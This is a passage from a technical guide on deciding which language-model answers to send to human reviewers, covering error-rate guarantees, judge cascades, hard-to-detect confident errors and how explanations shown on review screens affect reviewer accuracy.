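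However, the signal had given the model its probability of being right. Without it, the match fell to about 84% across all cost ratios, and to between 48% and 68% at a ratio of 4. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the probability. Training had taught it to apply the cost rule, not to recognise its own likely errors. A few lines of code can apply the rule just as well, so estimating the probability is a better use of a team's effort.

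### Guaranteeing an error rate

A team that can't put a price on errors can set a maximum selective risk instead. It shouldn't just pick a threshold that met the limit in a test, because the sample may have been lucky. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, allow for this with an upper confidence bound:

1. Label a calibration set of answers that played no part in building the gate.
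2. List the candidate thresholds in advance.
3. For each threshold, count the accepted answers and the errors among them, and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. Choose the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the bound within the limit.
5. If no threshold qualifies, don't accept any answers automatically.

The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound. At 95% confidence, it is the error rate at which a sample with so few errors would occur only 5% of the time. If the true error rate is U, the chance of seeing no errors in n accepted answers is (1 − U)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives:

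U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%, a team needs at least 149 accepted answers with no errors, since ln(0.05)/ln(0.98) is 148.3. With one error, the team needs 236 answers, and with two it needs 313. To claim an error rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995 accepted answers with no errors.

These figures count only accepted answers, so a gate with 70% coverage needs about 213 labelled cases to produce 149. Even a gate with a true error rate of 1% has only a 22% chance of passing a test this small, which requires 149 answers without an error. A team should plan to label several hundred cases.

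The cases must also be independent. Lonkar warns that counting pages from one bank statement, or invoices from one supplier, as separate trials can make the result look much more certain than it is.

Testing many thresholds raises the chance that one passes by luck. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues divided the permitted 5% chance of a false guarantee among the 101 thresholds they tested. With that correction, claiming an error rate below 2% requires 377 accepted answers with no errors. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes how to avoid the correction by choosing one threshold on part of the labelled data and calculating its error bound on the rest.

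Unlike the cost rule, this method works with any score, including a raw gap. A score that ranks answers badly just leads to low coverage. Dong and Shinnou tested the method with a score based on how much ten sampled answers differed in meaning. Qwen2.5-14B got 16.8% of a set of commonsense questions wrong. With an error limit of 10%, the gate accepted 86.5% of its answers, and 9.2% of those were wrong. With a limit of 5%, it accepted 66.1%, and 4.4% of those were wrong. Vicuna-13B got 34.7% of the questions wrong, and in 86 of 100 trials no threshold met the 5% limit for it. These experiments didn't correct for the number of thresholds, so they illustrate the trade-off better than they test the guarantee.

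The guarantee holds only if future cases resemble the calibration set. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a 10% limit for three small models. When the mix of easy and hard questions changed, a single threshold broke the limit in up to 47% of trials. Even with an unchanged mix of school science questions, it broke the limit in 9% to 11% of trials instead of the intended 5%, possibly because the method tried 100 thresholds without correcting for the number tried. Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions eliminated the violations for Qwen3-4B but cut its coverage from 85% to 48%.

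The guarantee also applies only to the average over all accepted answers. A gate can meet a 2% error limit overall and still have a much higher error rate on one rare type of question, so a team that needs a limit for each type must label enough cases of each.

### A cascade of judges

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a gate can do with confidence alone. JEV is a low-cost model that assigns a probability to each possible verdict but writes no explanation. Li and colleagues used it to compare pairs of responses and check facts. When JEV's highest probability fell below a threshold, GPT-6 Astra judged the case independently. The reviewer was a model rather than a person, but the gate works the same way.

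At a threshold of 0.9, the cascade escalated 23% of 4,850 judgments. It got 90.2% right for 33% of the fee of using GPT-6 Astra alone, which got 90.0% right. Escalating cases at random for the same fee as the cascade would have got 89.0% right.

Those results come from testing a range of thresholds on the same data. Li and colleagues also fixed a threshold of 0.9 in advance and tested it on 1,610 held-out pairs. The cascade escalated 31.5% of the pairs and cost 41% as much as GPT-6 Astra alone. Its accuracy was 93.4%, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

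On two new sets of harder questions, JEV alone got only 76.1% right. With thresholds chosen from 100 labelled pairs per set, the cascade matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy of 90.2%. But because its first model, JEV, was weak on these questions, the cascade had to escalate 74% of cases even with good thresholds, and it saved only about a quarter of the fee.

No single threshold suited every task. To stay within half a point of GPT-6 Astra's accuracy, the cascade needed no escalation on one dataset, a threshold of 0.8 on another, and 0.99 on a third. Adjusting JEV's probabilities with a small labelled sample from each dataset improved them on one dataset but made them worse on the other two.

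The simulations also show why a team should use a confidence bound when choosing a threshold from a small sample. Li and colleagues looked for the cheapest threshold that would lose no more than two points of accuracy. Thresholds that met this limit in the labelled sample exceeded it on the remaining cases in 40% to 50% of trials. When they required a pessimistic estimate of the loss to meet the limit, the failure rate fell to about 5% with roughly 100 labels.

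### Deferring the longest traces

Zellinger and Thomson set their threshold by the number of reviews instead of by cost or risk. To defer 10% of questions, for example, their gate sends a question to a person if its trace is longer than 90% of the others. This method needs no labelled cases, but it guarantees nothing about the errors that remain.

Their results for DeepSeek R1 show that extra reviews can catch fewer errors per review. The model got 5.8% of 500 mathematics problems wrong. Deferring the 7.5% of answers with the longest reasoning traces cut the error rate on the rest by about two percentage points, and deferring 20% cut it to 3%. By rough arithmetic, the first 38 reviews caught about 11 errors and the next 62 caught about six. At $10 a review, those six errors cost around $100 each to find, so the extra reviews are worthwhile if a missed error costs $200 but not if it costs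 $50.

Zellinger and Thomson assumed that the human expert answers every deferred question instantly and correctly. They point out that an expert should be chosen for accuracy on questions that are hard for the model, since overall accuracy may be a poor guide.

### Testing the gate before and after launch

The main test compares the new gate with confidence alone at equal coverage. The team only has to label the answers that one gate defers and the other doesn't, because only those can affect which gate catches more errors. Suppose each gate defers 200 of 1,000 answers, and 160 of those are the same. That leaves 40 answers that only the new gate defers and 40 that only the confidence gate defers. If the first group contains 15 errors and the second contains five, the new gate catches ten more errors. If the two gates were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of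 the time.

A team can also fix the error rate and compare how many reviews each method needs to reach it. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) did this with a model that worked out the sequence of treatments each patient had received. To get the error rate among unreviewed patients down to 5%, clinicians had to review 44.6% of patients using the paper's selection method, 62.2% when starting with the lowest stated confidence, and 81.9% when choosing at random. The group had only 136 patients, so the paper's method needed about 21 fewer reviews than starting with the lowest confidence.

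Some apparent errors will turn out to be mistakes in the labels. Li and colleagues had a researcher recheck items that either judge seemed to have got wrong. The researcher didn't see the original labels or the judges' verdicts. Of 26 factual items that both judges seemed to have got wrong, 24 had labels that the evidence didn't support. A recheck should also include some apparent successes, because a wrong label can hide a real error.

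After launch, reviewers see only the deferred answers, which are the ones most likely to be wrong. The team can't tell from their corrections how many errors the gate is letting through, and refitting the gate on those cases alone could bias it. The team should also send reviewers a random sample of accepted answers. If it samples 40 of 800 accepted answers and finds two errors, it can estimate that about 5% of the 800, or 40 answers, are wrong. This estimate is rough, but repeated samples will make it more precise. Checking 149 randomly chosen accepted answers without finding an error would again support a claim that less than 2% of accepted answers are wrong.

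Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Judge*, built extra reviews into the gate. Their system selects some additional cases for review, accounts for how it chose them, and uses the reviewers' answers to correct the AI and update the threshold. On videos of workplace hazards, with a 5% limit on errors, it sent 21.7% of cases to people, compared with 57.1% for a standard confidence gate. Part of that reduction came from improving the AI's answers. The 5% limit applies to all cases, with every reviewed case counted as correct, so it would allow an error rate of up to 6.4% among the answers accepted without review.

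Any change to the model, the prompt or the judge that scores explanations can invalidate the threshold. Salem and colleagues found that recalibrating could restore the guarantee after the prompt changed. A team should therefore run every new version on recent labelled cases before it goes live, and send all answers to review if no threshold meets the limit.

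## Errors that pass both checks

In the worked example with 1,000 answers, both the either-signal rule and the fitted combination missed the same 28 errors. The model was confident in those answers and explained them well, so there was no mismatch to detect. Changing the weights can't help, because 672 correct answers have the same two scores. Finding these errors requires information from outside the response, such as a source document, an independent solver, or the model's answer to an altered version of the question.

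These errors also don't stand out in a gate's logs, but the wrong answers found in random audits may share a pattern. The pattern can suggest a cause, and the cause determines which outside check is worth adding.

### An irrelevant passage in sixty economics problems

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested how a misleading input affects answers and explanations. It used 60 graduate microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer and a worked solution. A second version of each problem added a red herring, a passage that looked relevant but changed neither the answer nor the method. Each version had two prompts, one of which asked for a complete explanation. Thirty-eight models answered all four variants of each problem five times, which produced 45,402 scored responses.

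A judge model compared each response with the verified answer and the worked solution. A second judge agreed with it about 97.6% of the answers in a sample. These are the results when the prompt asked for an explanation:

| | Original problem | With the irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning correct | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Explanation given | 93.2% | 92.4% |
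| Answer follows from the explanation | 85.9% | 84.6% |

The passage cut accuracy by 13 points and correct reasoning by 12, but coherence hardly changed. Explanations were coherent in 84.6% of responses, but only 49.1% of answers were right. Even if every right answer had a coherent explanation, at least 35.5% of responses were coherent and wrong. That is at least 70% of the errors, since 50.9% of responses were wrong. Sending every incoherent response to a human would mean reviewing 15.4% of the answers and would catch at most 30% of the errors.

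The original problems had the same weakness to a lesser degree. By the same calculation, at least 23.7% of the responses to them were coherent and wrong, or 63% of the errors.

Other possible warning signs didn't help either. Across all the models, token counts and cost stayed about the same with the passage, and responses arrived about 12% faster. A gate that deferred long traces would therefore have been no more likely to defer these answers. Agreement across the five attempts barely changed on average. Reasoning models lost about as much accuracy as models without a reasoning mode, but their answers became slightly less stable, while the other models' answers became slightly more stable.

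Akimitsu also asked the models to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The passage cut accuracy from 66.6% to 49.0% on the quarter of cases that models rated easiest, and from 38.1% to 32.0% on the quarter they rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because models had never solved 42% of the hardest-rated cases in their original form, compared with 14% of the easiest-rated ones, so the passage couldn't lower accuracy on those cases. Among cases that a model had solved at least half the time, the link between rated difficulty and lost accuracy was about half as strong.

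The paper treats these ratings as a form of confidence, but they describe the question, not a particular answer. The experiment didn't collect stated confidence, so it can't show how many of the coherent errors would have passed a confidence threshold. It does suggest that a team shouldn't skip review just because a question looks easy to the model.

Irrelevant material might be an old note in a patient's chart or an earlier message in an email thread. If it is causing errors, the audited error rate should be higher for cases that contain such material than for similar cases that don't. A source lookup may miss the problem, because a reason taken from the old note does appear in the input.

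The most direct check, as with suspected hints, is to remove the material and see whether the answer changes. This will cause some false alarms, because whoever trims the input may remove something important. An independent solver should also get the trimmed version, since 37 of the 38 models did worse with the passage present.

### When every attempt repeats the mistake

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike, which would make agreement between attempts a weaker check. The study used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, because their reasoning can be turned on or off without changing anything else about the model. Each model answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times in each mode.

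The main measure is the probability that two randomly chosen wrong attempts at the same question give the same answer:

collision = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong attempts and nₐ is the number that gave wrong answer a. If all eight attempts are wrong, with six answering B and two answering C, the collision is (6 × 5 + 2 × 1) / (8 × 7), or 0.57.

Reasoning raised the average collision in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. The average rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, and from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model on graduate-level science questions. It also rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning.

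Reasoning also made errors less common, cutting the share of questions on which fewer than half the attempts were right from 36.9% to 13.6%. A reasoning model therefore leaves fewer errors to find, but those that remain are more likely to repeat. Agreement still ranked answers fairly well. Outside the main mathematics benchmark, its AUROC fell with reasoning from 0.869 to 0.805 for the smaller model and from 0.893 to 0.830 for the larger one.

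A detector can have a good overall AUROC and still fail completely on repeated errors. In a 2025 experiment cited by Althoubi, Tan and colleagues collected 15 attempts per question. A detector based on differences in meaning between attempts had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied, but 0.46, about chance level, on errors that appeared in every attempt.

Giving more weight to confident attempts didn't fix the problem. Althoubi compared such weighting with a plain majority vote in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and found no significant improvement in any of them. The two votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. This is consistent with Del and colleagues' finding that confidence and agreement work well together, because they used the two signals to rank answers rather than to choose one.

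A judge can share the model's mistake too, especially if both learned it from similar text. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* found that judges' errors overlapped and that second opinions added little on logical contradictions or broken instructions. A majority vote of three judges did worse than the best single judge on three of the five types of error tested. A judge's confidence wasn't a safe guide either, as GPT-6 Sol made 69% of its errors at a confidence of 0.9 or more.

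Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, and a gate sends every disagreement to a human reviewer. Both models would be wrong on only 1% of questions if their errors were independent, but on at least 5% if the second model shared half of the first one's misconceptions. When both give the same wrong answer, the gate accepts it.

A team can measure how often errors pass both checks by rerunning the cases where its audits found errors. If the model repeats most of the errors and the judge approves them, adding more attempts or similar judges won't help much. A source lookup, or code that takes its numbers directly from the records, is more independent because it gets the answer a different way. A model from another developer is a weaker substitute, and the team should first use labelled cases to measure how often the two models make the same mistake.

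### Near-certain errors after post-training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 22,267 factual questions to compare five models before and after post-training. It measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigned to the tokens in its answer, not as a percentage the model stated.

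Post-training led models to give 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with an average probability of at least 0.95. For Qwen3-8B, the number rose from 50 to 1,768. The exact figures are uncertain because the paper's tables conflict. One shows Mistral-7B becoming less accurate after post-training, while another shows it becoming more accurate on both sets of questions. Both show a large rise in near-certain errors.

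The researchers then took only the answers with a probability of at least 0.95 and rejected the least certain fifth of them. Accuracy among the remaining answers rose from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral-7B and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen3-8B.

These gains are larger than they sound. They imply that the rejected fifth contained about 30% of Mistral's errors and 37% of Qwen's, while a random fifth would contain 20%. The test is also harder than ordinary deferral because it excludes every answer with confidence below 0.95, which a gate would normally defer first. Still, about one in five of the remaining answers was wrong. The result covers two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and stated confidence could behave differently.

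Resampling did little to separate these errors from right answers. At a typical sampling temperature, 68% of Mistral's near-certain errors persisted across ten new attempts. Agreement among the attempts distinguished errors from right answers only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance. Asking Llama-3-8B to review its first answer did little better, eliminating 4.9% of the near-certain errors but preserving only 81.4% of the right answers.

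Huang and colleagues think preference training is partly responsible. A common method trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, and the training objective always rewards a wider gap between the two responses' probabilities, even when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Capping that reward reduced near-certain errors by 2.4% after one pass through the training data and by 35.3% after eight passes. Teams that train their own models could try this, but most teams have to detect the errors afterwards.

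To look for this failure, a team can plot the audited error rate for the model's most confident answers before and after each update, and group those answers by how obscure their subjects are. On one set of questions, errors made with near certainty were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month. The best check here is to look up the answer in a reliable source, since asking the model again tends to produce the same false name.

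### Answering from prior associations

A model can also get a question wrong even when it knows all the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a description that could fit either Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein, followed by the statement that the person did not formulate special relativity. A model may still answer Einstein because it associates the theory with his name so strongly that it misses the "not".

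The researchers wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. The description in each question fitted both scientists except for one decisive fact. They also asked about that fact separately for each scientist, to test whether the model knew it.

Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. Depending on the combination, the model had answered both separate questions correctly in 36% to 80% of the errors. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning got 699 questions wrong, and for 424 of them it had answered both separate questions correctly.

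Models made similar mistakes in everyday situations. One question described a tester waiting to check a trailer's brakes and asked whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. A model chose to walk. On 500 such questions, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

Hu and colleagues describe the errors about scientists as often confident but don't report stated confidence. They do report how well other uncertainty signals detected the errors of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Three methods based on differences between outputs had AUROCs of only 0.528 to 0.580. A checker that had access to the scientists' profiles and compared the evidence for both candidates reached 0.987. Putting the profiles in the prompt prevented most of the errors, and six of the eight combinations then had none.

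A team can look through audited errors for wrong answers that would be right for a more familiar version of the question. Looking for famous names won't work, because the wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions but in only 45% to 57% of the errors.

If no source is available, a gate can put the decisive facts to the model as separate questions and send the original answer for human review if it conflicts with the replies. On Claude's results, this would have caught at least the 424 errors where Claude answered both separate questions correctly. It would have raised false alarms on at most 417 right answers, because a right answer can conflict with the replies only if at least one reply is wrong. However, the researchers knew which fact was decisive. A gate would have to identify it from the prompt, and it might miss the same "not" that the model missed.

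### Right answers with poor explanations

The checks can also make the opposite error and send correct answers to reviewers. A model that names Canberra as the capital of Australia has no useful steps to show, so a check designed for multi-step explanations may give its answer a low score. Models can also reach a correct answer through a flawed argument, or return only the answer with their reasoning hidden.

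In Akimitsu's experiment, GPT-5.5 often returned a single word or number when the prompt asked for an explanation, even after several hundred tokens of hidden reasoning. The grading counted this as no explanation, and so as a reasoning failure. On the original problems, 62.2% of answers were correct, but only 57.9% of responses had correct reasoning. At least 4.3% of responses, or 7% of the right answers, therefore had a correct answer but would have failed even a check against the full solution.

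A gate should record a missing explanation as missing, not as a score of zero. A fitted combination can include a separate term for it:

logit P(correct) = a + bC + dQ + gM

M is 1 if the explanation is missing and 0 otherwise. When M is 1, Q is 0. The labelled cases determine g, which adjusts for how often answers without explanations are right. Such answers may be safe to accept on easy factual questions.

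The team can also ask the model for an explanation. In the economics experiment, asking raised the share of responses that included an explanation from 58% to 93%. Accuracy rose by about six points, and the cost per right answer rose only from $0.028 to $0.031. An explanation written after the answer to justify it would be less useful, because a model can learn to defend wrong answers persuasively.

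Some apparent false alarms are lucky guesses. Althoubi gives a way to estimate how many there are on a multiple-choice test. If a model has accuracy a, and a random guess is right with probability c, the share of questions it knows is:

K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of a set of four-option questions right. If the model chooses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, c = 0.25 and K is about 18%, so about 53% of its right answers were guesses. A poor explanation for one of these guesses is a useful warning, even though the test counts the flag as a mistake. Guesses are much less likely to be right on open-ended questions, so multiple-choice tests can make explanation checks look worse than they would be in use.

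If the gate logs which check caused each deferral, reviewers' decisions reveal which checks cause false alarms. If reviewers approve 95% of the answers flagged for a missing step but only 60% of those flagged for an unsupported citation, the missing-step check is probably wasting their time. A source lookup or independent solver can remove some false alarms from the queue before a person sees them. For example, if code that uses the patient's current weight and the correct protocol gives the same dose as the model, a terse explanation is a poor reason to defer.

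### How often a flag is right

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. If π is the model's error rate, R is the share of wrong answers the check flags and F is the share of right answers it flags, then:

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

Two judges in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* provide realistic values for R and F. On a test of whether a source supports a response, Perplexity Decider flagged 68.5% of the bad responses and 3.2% of the good ones. GPT-6 Sol flagged 94.1% and 28.8%. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on good and bad responses, was almost identical at about 82.7%. Here is what each would do with 1,000 answers, if those rates stayed the same and every unsupported answer was wrong:

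| Wrong answers | Judge | Errors flagged | Right answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 (35%) | Perplexity Decider | 240 | 21 | 92% |
| 350 (35%) | GPT-6 Sol | 329 | 187 | 64% |
| 100 (10%) | Perplexity Decider | 69 | 29 | 70% |
| 100 (10%) | GPT-6 Sol | 94 | 259 | 27% |
| 20 (2%) | Perplexity Decider | 14 | 31 | 30% |
| 20 (2%) | GPT-6 Sol | 19 | 282 | 6% |

The test set had an error rate of about 35%, so a team with an accurate model would be far too optimistic about its review queue if it relied on these results.

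Flags with low precision can still be worth reviewing. If a review costs $10 and an error costs $200, the cost rule justifies a review whenever an answer has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. Even GPT-6 Sol's flags barely meet that threshold when 2% of all answers are wrong. If only 1% were wrong, the precision of its flags would fall to about 3%, too low to justify reviewing them.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but it can also miss most of the errors. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) tested a detector of unsupported answers that reasoned before each verdict. At its normal threshold, the detector caught 82.9% of unsupported answers and wrongly flagged 17.3% of supported ones. With false alarms limited to 1% of supported answers, it caught only 35.4% of unsupported ones. If 20 of 1,000 answers were unsupported, the normal threshold would catch about 17 of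 them and raise about 170 false alarms, while the strict one would catch about seven and raise about ten.

A detector's own reasoning can make it confidently wrong. Chegini and colleagues followed one harmless message through a safety classifier and saw the probability of "unsafe" rise from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. A threshold high enough to remove a false alarm like that would also remove most of the correct ones. With false alarms limited to 1%, their fine-tuned safety classifier caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it. Reasoning did better on some datasets, and averaging the scores from both modes generally matched or beat the better mode.

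They also compared token probabilities with confidence that the classifier stated as a number. At the same 1% limit, stated confidence from QwQ-32B with reasoning caught no unsafe texts on four of nine datasets, probably because the model used too few different numbers. A team that needs few false alarms should therefore take a judge's score from its token probabilities if the provider makes them available.

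A check can look worse simply because the model improved. If an update cuts the model's error rate from 10% to 2%, the precision of Perplexity Decider's flags falls from 70% to 30%, even though the check is as good as before at telling right answers from wrong ones.

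## What reviewers do with deferred cases

Sending an answer to a person helps only if that person is more likely than the model to get it right. A gate picks out the cases that are hardest for the model, and these are often hard for people too. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example. Individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time about whether photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. On photographs that a model had deferred, the experiment's participants were right only 58.4% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

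That gap overstates the effect of deferral. The two groups were different people, and the researchers chose deferred pictures so that the model was wrong on half of them. Still, a team that planned its review process around the 96% figure would have fallen far short of it.

### Where people beat the model

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested deferral on a realistic task at Google DeepMind. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses to users, each with a trusted label of accurate or inaccurate. An AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. They ran the rater 50 times per sentence and used the most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of valid samples that agreed with that verdict, not as the confidence it stated. They also had 475 people recruited online rate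 the sentences without AI help.

| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with confidence of 0.62 or less |
|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 87.7% correct | 60.5% correct |
| People, majority vote | 80.6% correct | 71.3% correct |

The AI was more accurate overall, but people were more accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was below 0.62. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%, about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI gave alone. The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold on the same data, so the gain may be slightly overstated. The combination beat the AI alone only at thresholds below 0.74, so deferring many more cases would have removed the gain.

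People also did worse on the deferred sentences than on the full set. A team that expected 80.6% accuracy from its reviewers would have predicted 56 extra correct verdicts instead of 30, so the cost rule must use reviewers' error rate on deferred cases.

### What to put on the screen

A review screen can show the case alone, or add the model's answer, its explanation, the fact that the gate deferred the case, or the specific mismatch that triggered the deferral.

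Bondi and colleagues asked 198 people to judge 80 deferred pictures each, with or without a note that the model had deferred the picture, and with or without the model's prediction. The note alone raised accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%, perhaps because people concentrated harder. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over screens with and without the note.

The prediction did harm because people already tended to agree with the model when it was right. When people saw the prediction without the note, their accuracy rose by 5.1 points on pictures the model got right and fell by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. People were also more likely to follow the model when they were unsure of their own judgement, as they often will be in a queue of hard cases. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks or for experts.

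Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of AI help with no help, using separate groups that averaged 72 people. On the 280 deferred sentences, individuals without help were right 69.3% of the time. Showing people search results and selected quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict, raised this to 73.3%. No other form of help produced a statistically significant improvement.

Also showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict had large effects that cancelled out. People reached 84% to 86% accuracy when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. Showing a debate between two AI outputs with opposite verdicts made little difference whether the AI was right or wrong, possibly because people ignored the long text.

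The researchers then collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the deferred sentences, which raised the accuracy of the whole system to 91.3%. Some of the improvement probably came from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round with practised raters, the quotations no longer helped, and showing everything, including the verdict and confidence, made people less accurate. A team should therefore retest its review screen as reviewers gain experience.

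### When the explanation wins the reviewer over

A gate that looks for mismatches may correctly defer a confident answer because its explanation is unsupported, but the screen may then show the reviewer that same explanation. If the reviewer finds it convincing, they will approve the error for release.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* comes closest to testing what people do with a mismatch that nobody points out to them. In this 2025 study, 308 people answered factual questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, the AI answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent.

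People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Agreement was about 73% when there was no explanation, so a contradictory explanation did little to warn people. Only three wrong answers had contradictory explanations, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

People miss many flaws even when asked to look for them. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a model's reasoning about a moral situation and asked whether it contained an error. People reported an error in 69% of explanations with a contradiction, 66% of those with invented details, 39% of those with a missing step and 15.5% of those with no error. Confident wording reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 39%. This matters because the answers that a mismatch gate defers are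 likely to sound confident.

Longer explanations can also make people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra text doesn't make the answers more accurate. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, where 301 people read a model's explanations and estimated the probability that its answers were right. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy when 28 people tried to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

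Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging whether an answer was right when the wording of the explanation matched the model's internal confidence. Matching the wording may not help when confidence and explanation disagree, because a confident model's explanation would still sound certain. The gate's estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, based on both the confidence and the explanation, would probably guide the reviewer better.

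*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) is a conceptual paper on why visible reasoning might lead people to defer to AI. It argues that a reasoning trace makes a model look like a thinking agent, and that people then defer to the model if they also believe it knows more than they do. It cites a study in which some participants saw explanations that conflicted with known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". A reviewer who reacted this way would treat a mismatch as a sign of a gap in their own knowledge.

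Lack and colleagues conclude that developers should stop having models explain their outputs to users. They also cite evidence that experienced doctors resist wrong AI advice better than lay people do. Most of the experiments described here used members of the public, so their results may overstate the danger for specialist reviewers.

### When explanations help

Banning explanations would also give up their benefits. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) asked 80 people to check difficult claims based on Wikipedia. Accuracy was 59% with the claim alone, 74% with a ChatGPT explanation and 73% with retrieved Wikipedia passages. Checking a claim took 1.01 minutes with the explanation and 2.53 minutes with the passages. But when the explanation reached the wrong verdict, people were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who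 saw only the claim.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested several kinds of explanation on hard science and mathematics problems, with 25 people per group. An explanation that argued only for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 74.0% and of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%. An explanation that argued for and against the answer raised acceptance of right answers to 67.7% and reduced acceptance of wrong answers to 46.9%. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the differences for wrong answers could easily be due to chance.

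Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers to 75.0% and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged at 54.0%. These figures are more favourable than the paper's description of traces as persuasive whether or not the answer is right.

The table shows how much each addition changed people's accuracy, in percentage points:

| Source | Addition to the screen | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
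| Bondi and colleagues | Model's prediction | +5 | −9 |
| Si and colleagues | Explanation with a verdict | +26 | −14 |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | Explanation | +11 | −5 |
| Palod and colleagues | One-sided explanation | +14 | −4 |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against | +7 | +7 |
| Si and colleagues | Wikipedia passages | +18 | +5 |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | Links to sources | +6 | +10 |
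| Jain and colleagues | Search results and quotations | +8 | +3 |

Predictions and one-sided explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Source material helped in both cases, although some of the gains were small. Linking to the source may not be enough, because 189 of the 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* never clicked a link. A review screen should display the relevant passage.

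Whether reviewers do better with explanations or passages therefore depends on how often the deferred answers are right. In Si and colleagues' study, people who saw explanations were right 87% of the time when ChatGPT was right and 35% when it was wrong. People who saw passages were right 79% and 54% of the time, respectively. If those rates held elsewhere, explanations would beat passages only when the model was right on more than about 70% of the cases under review.

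People in Si and colleagues' study did slightly better with explanations than with passages because ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims. The AI in Jain and colleagues' study was right on only 60.5% of the deferred sentences. At that rate, reviewers would be about 66% accurate with explanations and 69% with passages. If a gate found errors so well that only 30% of deferred answers were right, the figures would be 51% and 62%. Explanations that help reviewers on ordinary cases can hurt their accuracy once a gate has concentrated the errors in the review queue.

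### Answering before seeing the model's reasons

Showing guidance only after a reviewer has answered may also reduce the danger. For *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, Strong, Men and Noble (2024) built a guided deferral system that detects spinal disorders in written MRI reports. In a pilot study, 20 biomedical researchers who weren't spine specialists judged the 30 cases the model was least certain about. Each person answered first and saw guidance only if the model disagreed. The guidance gave the main reason for the diagnosis, the main reason against it, a conclusion and a probability.

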